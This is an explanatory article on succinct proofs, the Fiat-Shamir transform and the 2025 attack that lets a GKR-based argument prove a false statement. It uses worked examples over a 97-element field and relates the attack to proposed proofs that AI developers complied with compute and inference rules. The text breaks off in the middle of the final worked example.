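# Attacks on the Fiat-Shamir Transform and What They Mean for Proofs of AI Compliance

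## What succinct proofs are and what they could show about AI

A succinct proof is a short piece of data that one party, the prover, uses to convince another, the verifier, that a long computation gave the claimed result. Checking the proof takes far less work than rerunning the computation, and the verifier does not have to trust the prover. Theorists developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, but it was impractical then. Thaler (2023) writes in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* that a naive implementation would take the prover trillions of years, even for very short computations. Succinct proofs have since become efficient enough that blockchains use them to check batches of transactions, and researchers now build them for neural networks. Most of these systems depend on the Fiat-Shamir transform, a 1986 technique that uses a hash function (a fixed public procedure that scrambles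 any input into a short number) to generate the random questions the verifier would otherwise ask. The transform has been used for decades, but Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that it can fail for a standard proof system.

### Three claims about a model

Suppose a regulator wants to check an AI company's claim about a large model. The regulator could run everything again using the training data and the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced), but the company will not want to hand these over, and the regulator has no data centre to run the computation in. Both difficulties get worse if the verifier is a rival state under a treaty. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) describe the general problem in *State of the Art Report*. A verifier specifies a computation, and a prover returns the output with a proof that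 must take much less work to check than the computation took to run. A compliance proof is a succinct proof of this kind that a developer offers as evidence that it kept a rule.

Some claims concern training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer may need to show that it has trained no model above some limit, which a proof about a single training run cannot do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that the developer would have to account for every workload in its data centres, and show that none of them contributed to a forbidden run and that together they use up the available capacity.

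A developer may also want to prove inference integrity, meaning that an answer came from the claimed model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two risks that users cannot reliably detect from the answers. A routing service may quietly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker may tamper with the text in transit. To address these risks, the provider would commit to one model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic mentions checks on "AI pacing requirements" as a possible use.

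A developer could also prove a property of the model, for instance that it reaches a certain score on inputs the auditor chooses, or that its training followed a declared privacy procedure. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one design in which the developer commits to a dataset and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for the value of any function they choose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists similar checks (compute, data, model properties, deployment) for a design that relies on a tamper-detecting processor attached to the AI chip.

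A valid proof shows only that the prover carried out a specified computation. Woodcock and colleagues distinguish this from program verification, which checks whether the program does what it should. A developer could prove that its model passed a test that measures nothing of interest. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) treats such proofs as evidence for an auditor, who still has to judge compliance.

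Making a proof takes much longer than checking one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a proving time of close to 15 minutes for a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model, compared with milliseconds to seconds for checking a typical proof. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern deployed models, rates proofs of inference as still needing research because of this overhead.

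### From a computation to a circuit

To produce a succinct proof about a computation, someone must first rewrite the computation as arithmetic over a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work. For example, the field of 97 elements consists of the whole numbers from 0 to 96, and after every operation we keep only the remainder after dividing by 97. So 50 + 60 is 13, and 10 × 10 is 3. Since 4 × 73 is 292, which leaves remainder 1, 73 is the field's equivalent of 1/4, and dividing by 4 means multiplying by 73. Real systems use much larger fields, often with between 2^128 and 2^256 elements.

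An arithmetic circuit is a computation written using only additions and multiplications in such a field. Thaler gives a small example that will be useful below. Its inputs are 3, 2, 3 and 1. The next layer computes 3 × 3 = 9, 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × 1 = 1, and the output layer computes 9 × 4 = 36 and 6 × 1 = 6. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest chain of operations, which is two here. Neural networks fit this format fairly well because most of their computation is matrix multiplication, which consists only of multiplications and additions. For functions that don't fit well, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, provers usually look up the answers in a table fixed in advance and prove that they used the table correctly.

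The circuit C usually has a public input x and a private input w, called the witness. The prover claims that some w exists for which C(x, w) = y, where y is the stated output. When a company proves that its model gave a certain answer, x could be the prompt, y the answer and w the weights. In many proof systems, the witness also includes the intermediate values of the computation. Another common format is R1CS, short for rank-1 constraint satisfaction, which replaces the gates with a list of equations. Each equation requires the product of two weighted sums of the variables to equal a third weighted sum.

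Few programmers want to write circuits, and with a zkVM they don't have to. A zkVM is a proof system built around a single circuit that imitates a computer processor and takes an ordinary program as input. Thaler names two zkVM projects: RISC Zero, which imitates a standard open processor design, and StarkWare's Cairo, which has its own instruction set. But a circuit made for one program can be much smaller, particularly when the program is a fixed sequence of steps such as a matrix multiplication.

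A circuit for a large computation may be far too big for the verifier to read each time, so the verifier keeps a circuit digest, a short fingerprint that is often a hash of the circuit's description. Khovratovich and colleagues write the digest as ⟨C⟩.

### Soundness and zero knowledge

A proof system is sound if the verifier accepts a false statement with only negligible probability. Most succinct proofs are, strictly speaking, arguments, which means that there are proofs of false statements that the verifier would accept, but finding one should take more computing power than any real prover has.

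Soundness as just defined guarantees only that a witness exists, which is sometimes not enough. For example, a company might publish a hash of its model and later want to prove something about "the weights behind this hash". Hash functions map long inputs to short outputs, so many strings match any given hash, and the existence of a match means almost nothing. The verifier wants to know that the company actually has such weights. Proof systems with this stronger guarantee are called arguments of knowledge, and the common acronym SNARK stands for succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge.

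A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. This property protects the prover, whereas soundness protects the verifier, and a system can have either without the other. Designers tend to add zero knowledge last. ChainSafe's *Understanding GKR* describes a common way, in which the prover adds a random polynomial to the original one so that the verifier sees only masked values. The label "ZK" is unreliable because, as the cryptographer Matthew Green remarks in the blog post *How to prove false statements?*, people in the Ethereum world apply it to succinct proofs in general.

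### Why different lists rarely agree at a random point

Everything that follows depends on one method for comparing long lists with little computation. We can turn a list of two numbers (a, b) from the field of 97 elements into the polynomial a(1 − X) + bX. It equals a at X = 0 and b at X = 1, so we can recover the list from the polynomial. The polynomial also has values at the other 95 points of the field.

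The lists (5, 12) and (8, 3) give the polynomials 5 + 7X and 8 − 5X. These are equal only where 12X = 3, that is, at X = 1/4, which is 73 in this field. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a verifier who compares the polynomials of two such lists at one random point will miss a difference with probability at most 1/97.

The same construction works for longer lists. Four numbers (a, b, c, d) become

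a(1 − X)(1 − Y) + b(1 − X)Y + cX(1 − Y) + dXY,

and in general a list of 2^v entries becomes a polynomial in v variables. This is the multilinear extension of the list: the unique polynomial, of degree at most one in each variable, that agrees with the list wherever all the variables are 0 or 1. By a result known as the Schwartz-Zippel lemma, the extensions of two different lists agree on at most a fraction v/|F| of all points, where |F| is the size of the field. A list of a million entries needs only 20 variables. In a field of 2^128 elements, a single random point therefore exposes a change in a single entry, except with probability 20/2^128.

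A polynomial commitment combines this trick with secrecy about the list. The prover sends a short value that commits it to one polynomial, and can later prove the polynomial's value at any point the verifier picks. Some schemes compute the short value with elliptic curves. Others build a tree of hashes by hashing a long table of values in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value is left. To reveal an entry, the prover supplies the neighbouring hashes on its path to the top. Thaler points out that the tree ties the prover to some table but does not ensure that the table comes from a polynomial of low degree, so these schemes need an additional test.

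### The GKR-based argument, step by step

The 2025 attack targets a proof system that combines a polynomial commitment with the GKR protocol, which Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced in 2008. GKR reduces a claim about a circuit's output, layer by layer, to a claim about its input. The prover and verifier first settle the parameters of the commitment scheme and agree on a circuit C, and the verifier stores the circuit's digest. Khovratovich and colleagues describe the rest of the exchange as follows.

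1. The prover sends a commitment to the multilinear extension of the witness, α = comm(w).
2. The prover states the public input x and the output y.
3. The verifier picks a random point r, sends it, and evaluates the multilinear extension of y there. The result is ŷ(r).
4. The two parties use the sumcheck protocol to turn the claim about ŷ(r) into a claim about the layer below, then the one below that, until only the input layer is left.
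5. The verifier checks the part of the last claim that concerns x directly, and has the prover open the commitment α for the part that concerns w.

In the small circuit above, let the witness be the inputs 3, 2, 3 and 1. The true output is (36, 6), whose extension is 36 − 30X. If the verifier picks r = 10, the extension equals −264 there, which is 27 in the field of 97 elements. A prover who falsely states the output (36, 7) has committed to the polynomial 36 − 29X, which equals 37 at r = 10. This reduces the false claim about a list to a false claim about one number, and the prover now has to convince the verifier that the value is 37 when it is actually 27.

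To test that number, the verifier uses the fact that each layer is a simple function of the one below it. Number the layers from the output, which is layer 0, and write W_i for the list of gate values in layer i and W̃_i for its extension. Then

W̃_i(z) = Σ [ add_i(z, b, c) · (W̃_{i+1}(b) + W̃_{i+1}(c)) + mult_i(z, b, c) · W̃_{i+1}(b) · W̃_{i+1}(c) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates b and c in the layer below. The functions add_i and mult_i are the multilinear extensions of a wiring table, which has a 1 wherever gate z adds or multiplies the values of b and c, and a 0 elsewhere. For the small circuit at z = 10 only two terms survive, (1 − 10) × (9 × 4) and 10 × (6 × 1), and they add up to −264 again. In a layer with a million gates the sum has a trillion terms, and the verifier cannot add them up.

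The sumcheck protocol lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial over all 0/1 inputs by handling one variable at a time. Thaler works through the polynomial g = 2X₁³ + X₁X₃ + X₂X₃, whose values at the eight 0/1 inputs add up to 12. The prover first sends 8X³ + 2X + 1, which is the sum over X₂ and X₃ with X₁ left as the variable X. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 11, add up to 12, and then picks a random value for X₁, say 2. The polynomial equals 69 at 2, so 69 is the next sum to check. For the second variable, the prover sends 34 + X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 69, and a random choice of 3 gives 37. For the third, the prover sends 16 + 5X, whose values 16 and 21 add up to 37, and a random choice of 6 gives 46. The verifier then computes g(2, 3, 6) itself, gets 46 and accepts.

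Suppose the prover had falsely claimed that the sum was 13. The true polynomial would fail the verifier's first check, so the prover must send a different polynomial of degree at most three. The two polynomials agree at no more than three points, so at least 94 of the field's 97 possible challenges leave the prover with another false sum to defend in the next round. At the end, the verifier compares the last value with g itself.

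In the GKR protocol, the final check for each layer needs the values of the extension of the layer below at two random points. The prover supplies both values, and the parties combine them into a single claim before moving to that layer, since otherwise the number of claims would double with every layer. For a circuit of depth d with S gates, the prover and verifier exchange on the order of d · log S field elements, and the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim is on the order of d · log S / |F|. For a circuit with a thousand layers and 2^40 gates, over a field of 2^128 elements, that chance is about 2^−113, up to a constant factor.

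The prover in this argument commits only to the witness, not to the values computed between input and output. ChainSafe presents this as the main advantage of GKR, because commitments are often the slowest part of making a proof.

The protocol's soundness also depends on making the prover name y and commit to w before learning r. If the prover knew in advance that r would be 10, it could easily cheat by claiming the false output (46, 15). The extension of that output is 46 − 31X, which equals −264 at X = 10, the same value that the true output gives. The prover would then have a true claim to defend and could follow the rules for the rest of the protocol.

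### The Fiat-Shamir step

All the verifier does during this exchange is send random numbers, and that makes it possible to do without the verifier's messages altogether. Under the Fiat-Shamir transform the prover computes the challenge as

r = h(⟨C⟩, x, y, α),

with h a public hash function applied to the circuit digest, the input, the output and the commitment. Each later challenge is likewise a hash that takes in what the prover has sent since. The prover writes down the entire exchange as one string. The verifier recomputes the hashes and makes the same checks as before.

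Thaler explains why simpler methods fail. If provers drew their own random numbers, they could choose r = 10 and then claim the false output (46, 15). Hashing only the round number is no better, since anyone can compute that hash beforehand. When the hash also includes y and α, changing the output from (36, 6) to (46, 15) changes r, and the false output will almost certainly not match at the new r. If the hash values are as good as random, the prover can only keep trying.

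Nobody sees those attempts when they are failed hashes, whereas a live verifier would notice a prover who failed a billion times. Engineers therefore want the fastest attack on a one-message proof to take at least 2^100 or 2^128 steps, while an error of 2^−60 may be enough for a live protocol in some settings. For scale, Thaler notes that slightly fewer than 2^64 evaluations of the hash function SHA-1 cost about $45,000 in 2020.

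The reason for accepting this is that a live proof convinces only the verifier who took part in it. An outsider who reads the transcript afterwards cannot rule out that the prover and verifier agreed on the challenges in advance. Anyone can check a one-message proof at any time, without a session with the prover. A developer could publish one with a model, and every party to a treaty could check the same string, even years later.

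The transform also changes what the prover knows when choosing a statement, because the hash function is public from the start. A system is adaptively sound if it remains sound when the prover chooses the statement with that knowledge. In the definition of Khovratovich and colleagues, an efficient algorithm receives the full specification of the hash function and the commitment scheme, and produces a circuit C, an input x, an output y and a proof. The system is adaptively sound if every such algorithm has only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept when no witness w satisfies C(x, w) = y. The prover's freedom to choose the circuit is important for compliance schemes, because the developer knows its own training code best and may well be the one who writes the circuit.

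The procedure for checking a one-message proof is itself a program, so a prover can prove that it checked another proof and accepted it. This is called a recursive proof. *How to prove false statements?* gives an example in which 1,000 servers each prove that they checked 1,000 transactions. Another server checks those 1,000 proofs and proves that it did, so its one short proof covers a million transactions. Training a model is a natural candidate for recursive proofs because it consists of many similar steps, and Xia and colleagues mention a system that folds the proofs of single steps into one certificate for the whole run. A circuit that checks a Fiat-Shamir proof must contain the hash function h, because it has to recompute that proof's challenges.

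## Why the Fiat-Shamir transform was trusted, and the early counterexamples

Nobody has proved that general-purpose Fiat-Shamir proofs are sound when the challenges come from an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256. Cryptographers trusted them because of a proof in an idealised setting, the random oracle model. From 1998 onwards, theorists found schemes that are secure in that setting and insecure with every real hash function.

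### The random oracle model

Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway turned the random oracle model into an explicit method for designing cryptography. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) describes the method. Everyone, including the attacker, can send strings to an oracle, which returns the values of one function picked uniformly at random from all possible functions. The oracle behaves like a machine that flips coins to answer each new string and gives the same answer if the string comes up again. Nobody can learn anything about the function except by querying it. The designer proves a scheme secure in this setting, then replaces the oracle with a real hash function and assumes that the scheme is still secure.

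Fiat and Shamir invented their transform for digital signatures. They started from identification schemes with three messages: a first message α, a random challenge β, and a response γ that only the holder of a secret key can compute. To sign a document M, the holder computes β = h(α, M) instead of waiting for a challenge. In 1996 David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved that such signatures are secure in the random oracle model whenever the identification scheme is secure. Kalai (2006), in *Attacks on the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm and Program Obfuscation*, gives the intuition that querying a truly random function is essentially the same as talking to a verifier who sends random messages.

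A forger without the key cannot predict β before sending (α, M) to the oracle, and changing α afterwards only produces a fresh random β. Each query therefore amounts to one more attempt against a live verifier.

In many three-message protocols, a prover without a witness can answer at most one challenge for each first message. According to the blog post *The quantum security of Fiat-Shamir in Σ-protocols*, such a prover who makes q queries therefore succeeds with probability at most (q + 1)/2^λ, where 2^λ is the number of possible challenges. With 128-bit challenges, even 2^80 queries give a success probability of only about 2^−48.

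In the proof, we run the forger twice, giving a different random answer to one of its queries in the second run. If both runs end with valid responses to the same α, the two responses together reveal the secret key, which we assumed was infeasible to find. This works because we can change the oracle's answer at one point without changing anything else in the scheme.

### Protocols with many rounds

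The GKR-based argument has many challenges, and a Fiat-Shamir prover can retry each of them separately. Attema, Fehr and Klooß explain in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs* that if a prover can cheat with probability at most ε in an interactive protocol with µ challenges, a Fiat-Shamir prover who makes Q hash queries may be able to cheat with probability about Q^µ · ε.

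Suppose a protocol has 256 possible challenges, one of which lets a cheating prover succeed, and we repeat it 16 times in a row. With a live verifier, the prover must get that challenge all 16 times, which happens with probability 1/256^16, or 2^−128. Under the Fiat-Shamir transform, the prover can try different first messages until the hash gives the favourable challenge, which takes about 256 tries, and then do the same for each later repetition. Breaking all 16 takes about 4,096 hashes.

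Attema and colleagues call this kind of example contrived, because an engineer would run the copies in parallel and get all the challenges from one hash. But parallel copies can also weaken security if the protocol itself has several rounds. For t parallel copies of a typical protocol with µ challenges, where t is at least µ, they describe an attack that succeeds with probability about ½ · Q^µ · κ^t / µ^(µ+t). Here κ is the chance of cheating successfully in a single copy, so κ^t is the chance of cheating a live verifier in all t copies. Some published lattice-based protocols run a multi-round protocol in parallel like this.

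The analysis of a live protocol does not account for a prover that can go back. In 2016 Eli Ben-Sasson, Alessandro Chiesa and Nicholas Spooner defined a stronger property, state-restoration soundness. A protocol has this property if a cheating prover still fails when it can return the verifier to any earlier point in the conversation and receive a fresh challenge.

Round-by-round soundness, which Ran Canetti and others introduced in 2019, is often easier to check. It requires a way of labelling a conversation at every stage as doomed or not doomed. A conversation about a false statement starts out doomed, and the verifier rejects if it is still doomed at the end. Whatever the prover sends, a doomed conversation must stay doomed after the next random challenge, except with negligible probability. In *On Round-By-Round Soundness and State Restoration Attacks*, Holmgren (2019) proved that the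 two properties are equivalent and observed that a protocol can be secure under the Fiat-Shamir transform in the random oracle model without having either.

The sumcheck protocol passes the test. In the earlier example, at most three challenges in each round could rescue a prover with a false sum, so over a field of 2^128 elements each hash produces one with probability at most 3/2^128. A prover who tries 2^80 hashes therefore succeeds with probability less than 2^−46, however many rounds there are. The 16 repetitions above fail the test, because a prover who has got through 15 of them needs only one more favorable challenge, which each hash produces with probability 1/256.

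Attema and colleagues proved that the loss is also mild, a factor of Q + 1, for a broad class called special-sound protocols. In these protocols, anyone can compute the witness from enough accepting conversations that branch at the verifier's challenges. They add that designers often ignore the loss when choosing parameters.

These results concern the interactive protocol, but a succinct argument also contains commitments, and a prover who can go back might exploit those too. Many designers start with a protocol in which the prover hands over whole polynomials or other functions and the verifier queries them at a few points. They then replace each function with a short commitment and apply the Fiat-Shamir transform. *On the Fiat–Shamir Security of Succinct Arguments from Functional Commitments* (Chiesa, Guan and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier work had not proved this last step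 secure, even in special cases.

Their paper, last revised in June 2026, supplies the missing proof. The combined argument withstands state-restoration attacks if the original protocol does and if the commitment scheme stops a prover who can go back to an earlier state of the protocol from opening a commitment to a set of answers that no single function could give. Chiesa and colleagues show that several well-known commitment schemes meet this second condition. One result is a security proof for Plonk, a widely used proof system, under assumptions of the Diffie-Hellman type. This proof is also in the random oracle model.

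### Where the proof stops

Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, trace the weakness to the order of steps in these proofs, which fix an interactive protocol first and only then introduce the random oracle. The verifier's program and the circuit C cannot query this oracle, even if a malicious prover chose C. C also cannot contain a copy of the oracle, because a random function from 256-bit strings to 256-bit strings almost certainly has no description much shorter than its full table of 2^256 values.

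A real hash function is a short program that fits easily into a circuit, which breaks the security proof's trick of changing one answer. The proof has to replace one hash value with a fresh random value while the statement stays the same. If C computes that hash, the replacement can change C's output and therefore whether the statement is true.

For the same reason, the standard argument in the random oracle model does not cover recursive proofs, whose circuits always contain the hash function.

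To show that the gap in the proof could allow an attack, someone had to find a scheme that is secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function.

### Schemes that fail with every hash function

Such a scheme is easy to write down for one fixed hash function f. An honest party receives a message m, queries the oracle on m, and reveals its secret if the answer is f(m). A random oracle will almost never return f(m), so the secret is safe. When f replaces the oracle, the party reveals its secret every time. Canetti and colleagues give this example and then consider the obvious repair of choosing the scheme first and then picking the hash function at random from a large family.

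Each function f_s in the family has a description s. If it is infeasible with a random oracle to find an input that has some rare relationship to its own hash, it should also be infeasible with a good replacement for the oracle. Canetti and colleagues call this property correlation intractability and prove in a few lines that no family has it. Their proof uses the relationship that holds only for pairs of the form (s, f_s(s)). At most one output fits any given input, so a query to a random oracle satisfies the relationship with negligible probability. But anyone who knows s can satisfy it by hashing s.

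Applying a function to its own description is a form of diagonalization, a method that goes back to Georg Cantor's proof that some infinite sets are larger than others. In work on the Fiat-Shamir transform, a diagonalization attack now means one where the computation being proved includes computing the hash that produces the verifier's challenge.

Canetti and colleagues used the idea to build a signature scheme. The signer treats each message as the description of a function, applies that function to the message, and compares the result with the oracle's answer. If they match, the signer outputs the secret key, and otherwise it signs as usual. With a random oracle, a match practically never happens. With a real hash function, an attacker can ask for a signature on the hash function's description and receive the key. This version is too slow, because the signer must be prepared to run functions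 that take arbitrarily long. In the final version, the attacker instead supplies a short proof of the match, using a proof system by Silvio Micali. The scheme is contrived, since no sensible signer gives away its key when a message has a special form. Canetti and colleagues call their schemes "unnatural" and do not suggest that any scheme in the literature fails this way.

In 2001, Boaz Barak produced a more direct counterexample to the Fiat-Shamir transform while trying to build something useful. Assuming that collision-resistant hash functions exist, he constructed a constant-round zero-knowledge argument in which the verifier sends only random messages. An argument is zero-knowledge if there is a simulator, an algorithm that takes the code of any verifier and produces a convincing conversation with it, without a witness. Kalai, following an observation by Cynthia Dwork, Moni Naor, Omer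 Reingold and Larry Stockmeyer, explains why the simulator makes the transform insecure for this argument. The transform turns the verifier into a fixed public program, so a cheat can run the simulator on that program and obtain a proof that the verifier accepts.

To make the simulator possible, Barak had the prover begin by committing to a string long enough to hold a program. The verifier later accepts either a proof of the statement or a proof that the committed program predicted the verifier's random message. Barak's protocol needed more than three messages, so it left open whether the transform was safe for the three-message protocols Fiat and Shamir had designed it for.

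Goldwasser and Kalai settled that case in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* (2003). They modify a secure three-message identification scheme so that the verifier also accepts anyone who proves they knew in advance a function that computes the verifier's message. This is harmless with a live verifier, because the message is random and nobody can know such a function. After the transform, the function is h, which everybody knows, so anyone can get the verifier to accept.

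The difficulty was fitting this proof into three messages of limited length. The designer has to fix the length before anyone chooses h, and the code of h may be longer than any limit the designer picks. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore have the prover send a short commitment to the code and prove that the committed code produces the challenge. The known way to give such a proof in one message itself used the Fiat-Shamir transform. They got around this circularity by constructing three schemes and proving that at least one of them is a counterexample. They assumed only that one-way functions exist, which secure signatures already require. The extra rule is the contrived part, since it does nothing to identify anyone. Kalai stresses that particular schemes may still be secure, but any proof of their security would have to use the details of the scheme and its hash function.

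Later work moved closer to practice. Joe Kilian had designed a succinct argument in which the prover commits to a long proof with a hash tree, and the verifier checks the proof by asking the prover to open a few random positions. Micali's proof system is Kilian's protocol with the Fiat-Shamir transform applied, and many practical hash-based systems use the same design.

Bartusek, Bronfman and colleagues found two ways to make this construction unsound, whatever hash function supplies the challenges, in *On the (In)security of Kilian-Based SNARGs* (2019). The first uses a contrived hash function in the tree. Under strong but plausible assumptions, this function is collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. According to Arnon and Yogev, its design includes a succinct proof that the Fiat-Shamir hash has a particular input and output. The second uses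 a contrived version of the long proof, with some added interaction, and needs no unproved assumptions. In both cases, the overall protocol is the natural one and only a component is artificial.

Guan and Yogev have since shown, in *Micali’s SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (2025), that the right components can make Micali's construction sound with a real hash function, so no attack can succeed against every choice of components. Their result relies on strong assumptions and covers only provers who choose the statement before seeing the hash function.

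### A toy protocol

Arnon and Yogev describe a toy protocol, modelled mainly on Barak's, that they think captures essentially all known attacks. The prover supplies a circuit C, an input x and a 129-bit output y, and claims to know a witness w for which C(x, w) = y. The verifier starts with only x, y and ⟨C⟩, a digest of the circuit.

1. The prover sends α = comm(w), a short commitment to the witness.
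2. The verifier sends a random 128-bit challenge ρ.
3. The prover sends C and w in full.
4. The verifier checks that C matches the digest and that w matches the commitment. It then accepts if C(x, w) = y, or if C(x, w) is a 0 followed by ρ.

The protocol is useless in practice, since the prover sends everything, but it is sound. The prover chooses C, x and w before ρ arrives, so C(x, w) is already fixed and equals a 0 followed by ρ with probability at most 1/2^128.

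Now apply the Fiat-Shamir transform, so that ρ = h(⟨C⟩, x, y, α). A cheating prover takes x to be all zeros and claims that the output y is all ones. The prover then writes a circuit C* that does the following:

- read the witness w as a pair, consisting of a digest and an output;
- compute the commitment α = comm(w);
- hash the digest, x, the output and α to get ρ;
- output a 0 followed by ρ.

After building the circuit C*, the prover computes its digest ⟨C*⟩, sets w = (⟨C*⟩, y), and sends α, C* and w. The claim is false for every witness, because the output of C* always starts with 0 and y starts with 1. But with this witness, C* hashes the same values as the verifier, so it outputs a 0 followed by the verifier's challenge, and the verifier always accepts.

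With a four-bit challenge, for example, the claimed output is 11111. If the hash is 0110, the circuit outputs 00110. The verifier computes the same hash, confirms that 00110 is a 0 followed by 0110, and accepts the claim that the circuit outputs 11111.

The attack succeeds on the first try without relying on chance. It doesn't exploit any weakness in h, so if the designers switch to another hash function, the prover puts that one in the circuit instead.

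C* contains the procedure for computing the challenge rather than the challenge itself. The challenge depends on the digest of the circuit, so writing the challenge into the circuit would change the digest and therefore the challenge. The prover instead supplies the digest through the witness, which it fills in after the circuit is complete.

In the usual random oracle model, the attack is impossible because C* could not contain h. Arnon and Yogev point out that it becomes possible if circuits can query the oracle. So the attack needs only a circuit that can evaluate h, and it doesn't depend on the details of h's code.

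### Why practitioners set the counterexamples aside

The part that made these constructions fail was easy to identify, and nobody designing a proof system for ordinary use would have included it. Even Bartusek and colleagues called the earlier counterexamples "somewhat unsatisfying", because their inventors had tailored the protocols to make the transform fail.

Many people believed that a proof in the random oracle model ruled out structural flaws, so that any attack would have to exploit a defect in the particular hash function. In 1998, Canetti and colleagues showed that this is not true in general. But engineers could not use the result to tell which natural schemes were at risk, and for a long time no one knew of an attack on one.

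The assumption that security in the random oracle model carries over to a real hash function was also hard to give up. Researchers had proved the transform sound without it for specific protocols with specially designed hash functions, but Arnon and Yogev describe these methods as limited in scope and often inefficient. Nearly all SNARK-based systems still rely on the assumption.

Meanwhile, proof systems had come to meet one condition for the attack: they could handle almost any circuit, including one that computes the system's own hash function. Recursive proofs required such circuits. The toy protocol also needs a verifier that accepts a circuit for predicting the challenge. No widely used system seemed to have such a rule until Khovratovich and colleagues found an equivalent in the GKR-based argument.

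## How the 2025 attack proves a false statement

The attack grew out of a planned bounty. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), the Ethereum Foundation was preparing in October 2024 to reward anyone who could attack the Fiat-Shamir transform. Attackers could pick any proof protocol, as long as it used a popular hash function called Poseidon. The foundation asked the cryptographer Ron Rothblum to review the draft announcement, and he thought the wording was too loose because cryptographers had known for decades about contrived protocols that fail with every hash function. The foundation's cryptographers had not heard of that work. Rothblum, Dmitry Khovratovich and Lev Soukhanov then started working together, and Soukhanov suggested attacking a system based on GKR.

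The inventors of GKR had never recommended it for use with the Fiat-Shamir transform. Matthew Green notes in his blog post *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* that they hinted at a problem without showing one. Khovratovich and colleagues demonstrated a problem in a paper for the CRYPTO 2025 conference.

### The theorem and its condition on depth

The cost of a GKR proof grows with the depth of the circuit, so the argument comes with a depth d for the circuits it handles. In Theorem 1, Khovratovich and colleagues prove that the Fiat-Shamir version of the argument is not adaptively sound if

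d ≥ d_comm + d_h + O(1).

Here d_comm is the depth of a circuit that computes the polynomial commitment, d_h is the depth of a circuit that computes the hash function, and O(1) is a constant that allows for a few more operations.

The permitted circuits must be deep enough to compute a commitment and then hash it. The two depths add up because the hash needs the finished commitment as an input. For example, if the commitment took 300 layers and the hash 200, a limit slightly above 500 would be enough. Hash functions that work on bits rather than field elements also qualify, since arithmetic circuits can simulate Boolean ones. The theorem does not cover systems with a lower depth limit, but they may still be insecure.

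### Changing the true output instead of the claimed one

In the small circuit from earlier, a prover who knew the challenge would be 10 could claim (46, 15) instead of the true output (36, 6). The Fiat-Shamir transform blocks this trick by hashing the claimed output.

The verifier hashes only the circuit digest, the public input, the claimed output and the commitment to the witness. It doesn't hash the true output, which it doesn't have. The attack therefore keeps the claimed output fixed and makes the true output depend on the challenge.

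Suppose a circuit has two outputs and the prover claims that they are (0, 0). The extension of this list is 0 everywhere. If the true output is (a, b), with a and b different, its extension is

a(1 − X) + bX = a − (a − b)X,

which is 0 only at X = a/(a − b). If the challenge happens to be this number, the false claim and the true output give the same value, and the verifier's comparison misses the difference. We can call it the bad challenge. For the true output (36, 6) over the field of 97 elements, the bad challenge is 36/30, which is 40 in that field.

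When b is a − 1, the denominator is 1 and the bad challenge is a. A circuit that outputs (γ, γ − 1) therefore has γ as its bad challenge, and the prover only needs a circuit of this form whose first output equals the verifier's challenge.

The toy protocol had an explicit rule that made the verifier accept any circuit that output the challenge. GKR has no such rule, but its ordinary practice of comparing two lists at one random point creates a similar weakness. Arnon and Yogev describe the main attack similarly, explaining that someone who knows the challenge can find a different output whose extension agrees with that of the claimed output at that point.

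### A circuit that computes its own challenge

As with the toy protocol, the prover can't write the challenge into the circuit, because that would change the digest and therefore the challenge. Green points out that supplying the challenge through the public input or the witness fails in the same way, since the hash also includes x and the commitment.

Khovratovich and colleagues get around this by making the circuit do the hashing. Their Construction 1 is a circuit C* that has no public input. It reads its witness w as a circuit digest and takes three steps:

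1. Commit to the witness, and call the commitment α.
2. Hash the digest, the pair (0, 0) and α together, and call the result γ.
3. Return two numbers, first γ and then γ − 1.

The witness only has to be long enough to hold a digest. For a 256-bit digest and 128-bit field elements, two elements are enough.

The prover claims that some witness makes C* output (0, 0). No such witness exists, because the two outputs always differ by 1.

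To prove the false claim, the prover first writes C*, including the procedures for comm and h and the constant (0, 0). It computes the digest ⟨C*⟩ of the finished circuit and uses it as the witness. It then computes α = comm(⟨C*⟩) and the challenge r = h(⟨C*⟩, (0, 0), α). Each step uses only the results of earlier steps, so the prover never has to change the circuit.

As in the toy protocol, the apparent circularity disappears because the circuit receives its digest through the witness. C* doesn't check that the witness is its own digest. With any other witness it would still produce two outputs that differ by 1, but the first would almost certainly not match the verifier's challenge.

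The attack also relies on the prover committing only to the witness, which is the feature that makes GKR fast. If the prover also had to commit to the values computed inside the circuit, those values would include γ, so α would depend on γ. But γ is a hash of α, so the dependency would be circular again. Khovratovich and colleagues say that this feature enabled their attack, but they warn that other attacks may exist on systems without it.

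### The attack over a field of 97 elements

Suppose that in the field of 97 elements the digest of C* is 23, that the commitment to 23 is 58, and that h(23, (0, 0), 58) = 41. The circuit and the verifier get the inputs to the hash from different places, but the values are the same:

| Value | Source inside C* | Source for the verifier | Value in both cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit digest | The witness | Stored when the parties agreed on the circuit | 23 |
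| Output | A constant in the circuit | The prover's claim | (0, 0) |
| Commitment | Computed from the witness | Sent by the prover | 58 |
| Hash | γ | The challenge r | 41 |

The true output of C* is therefore (41, 40), and its extension is

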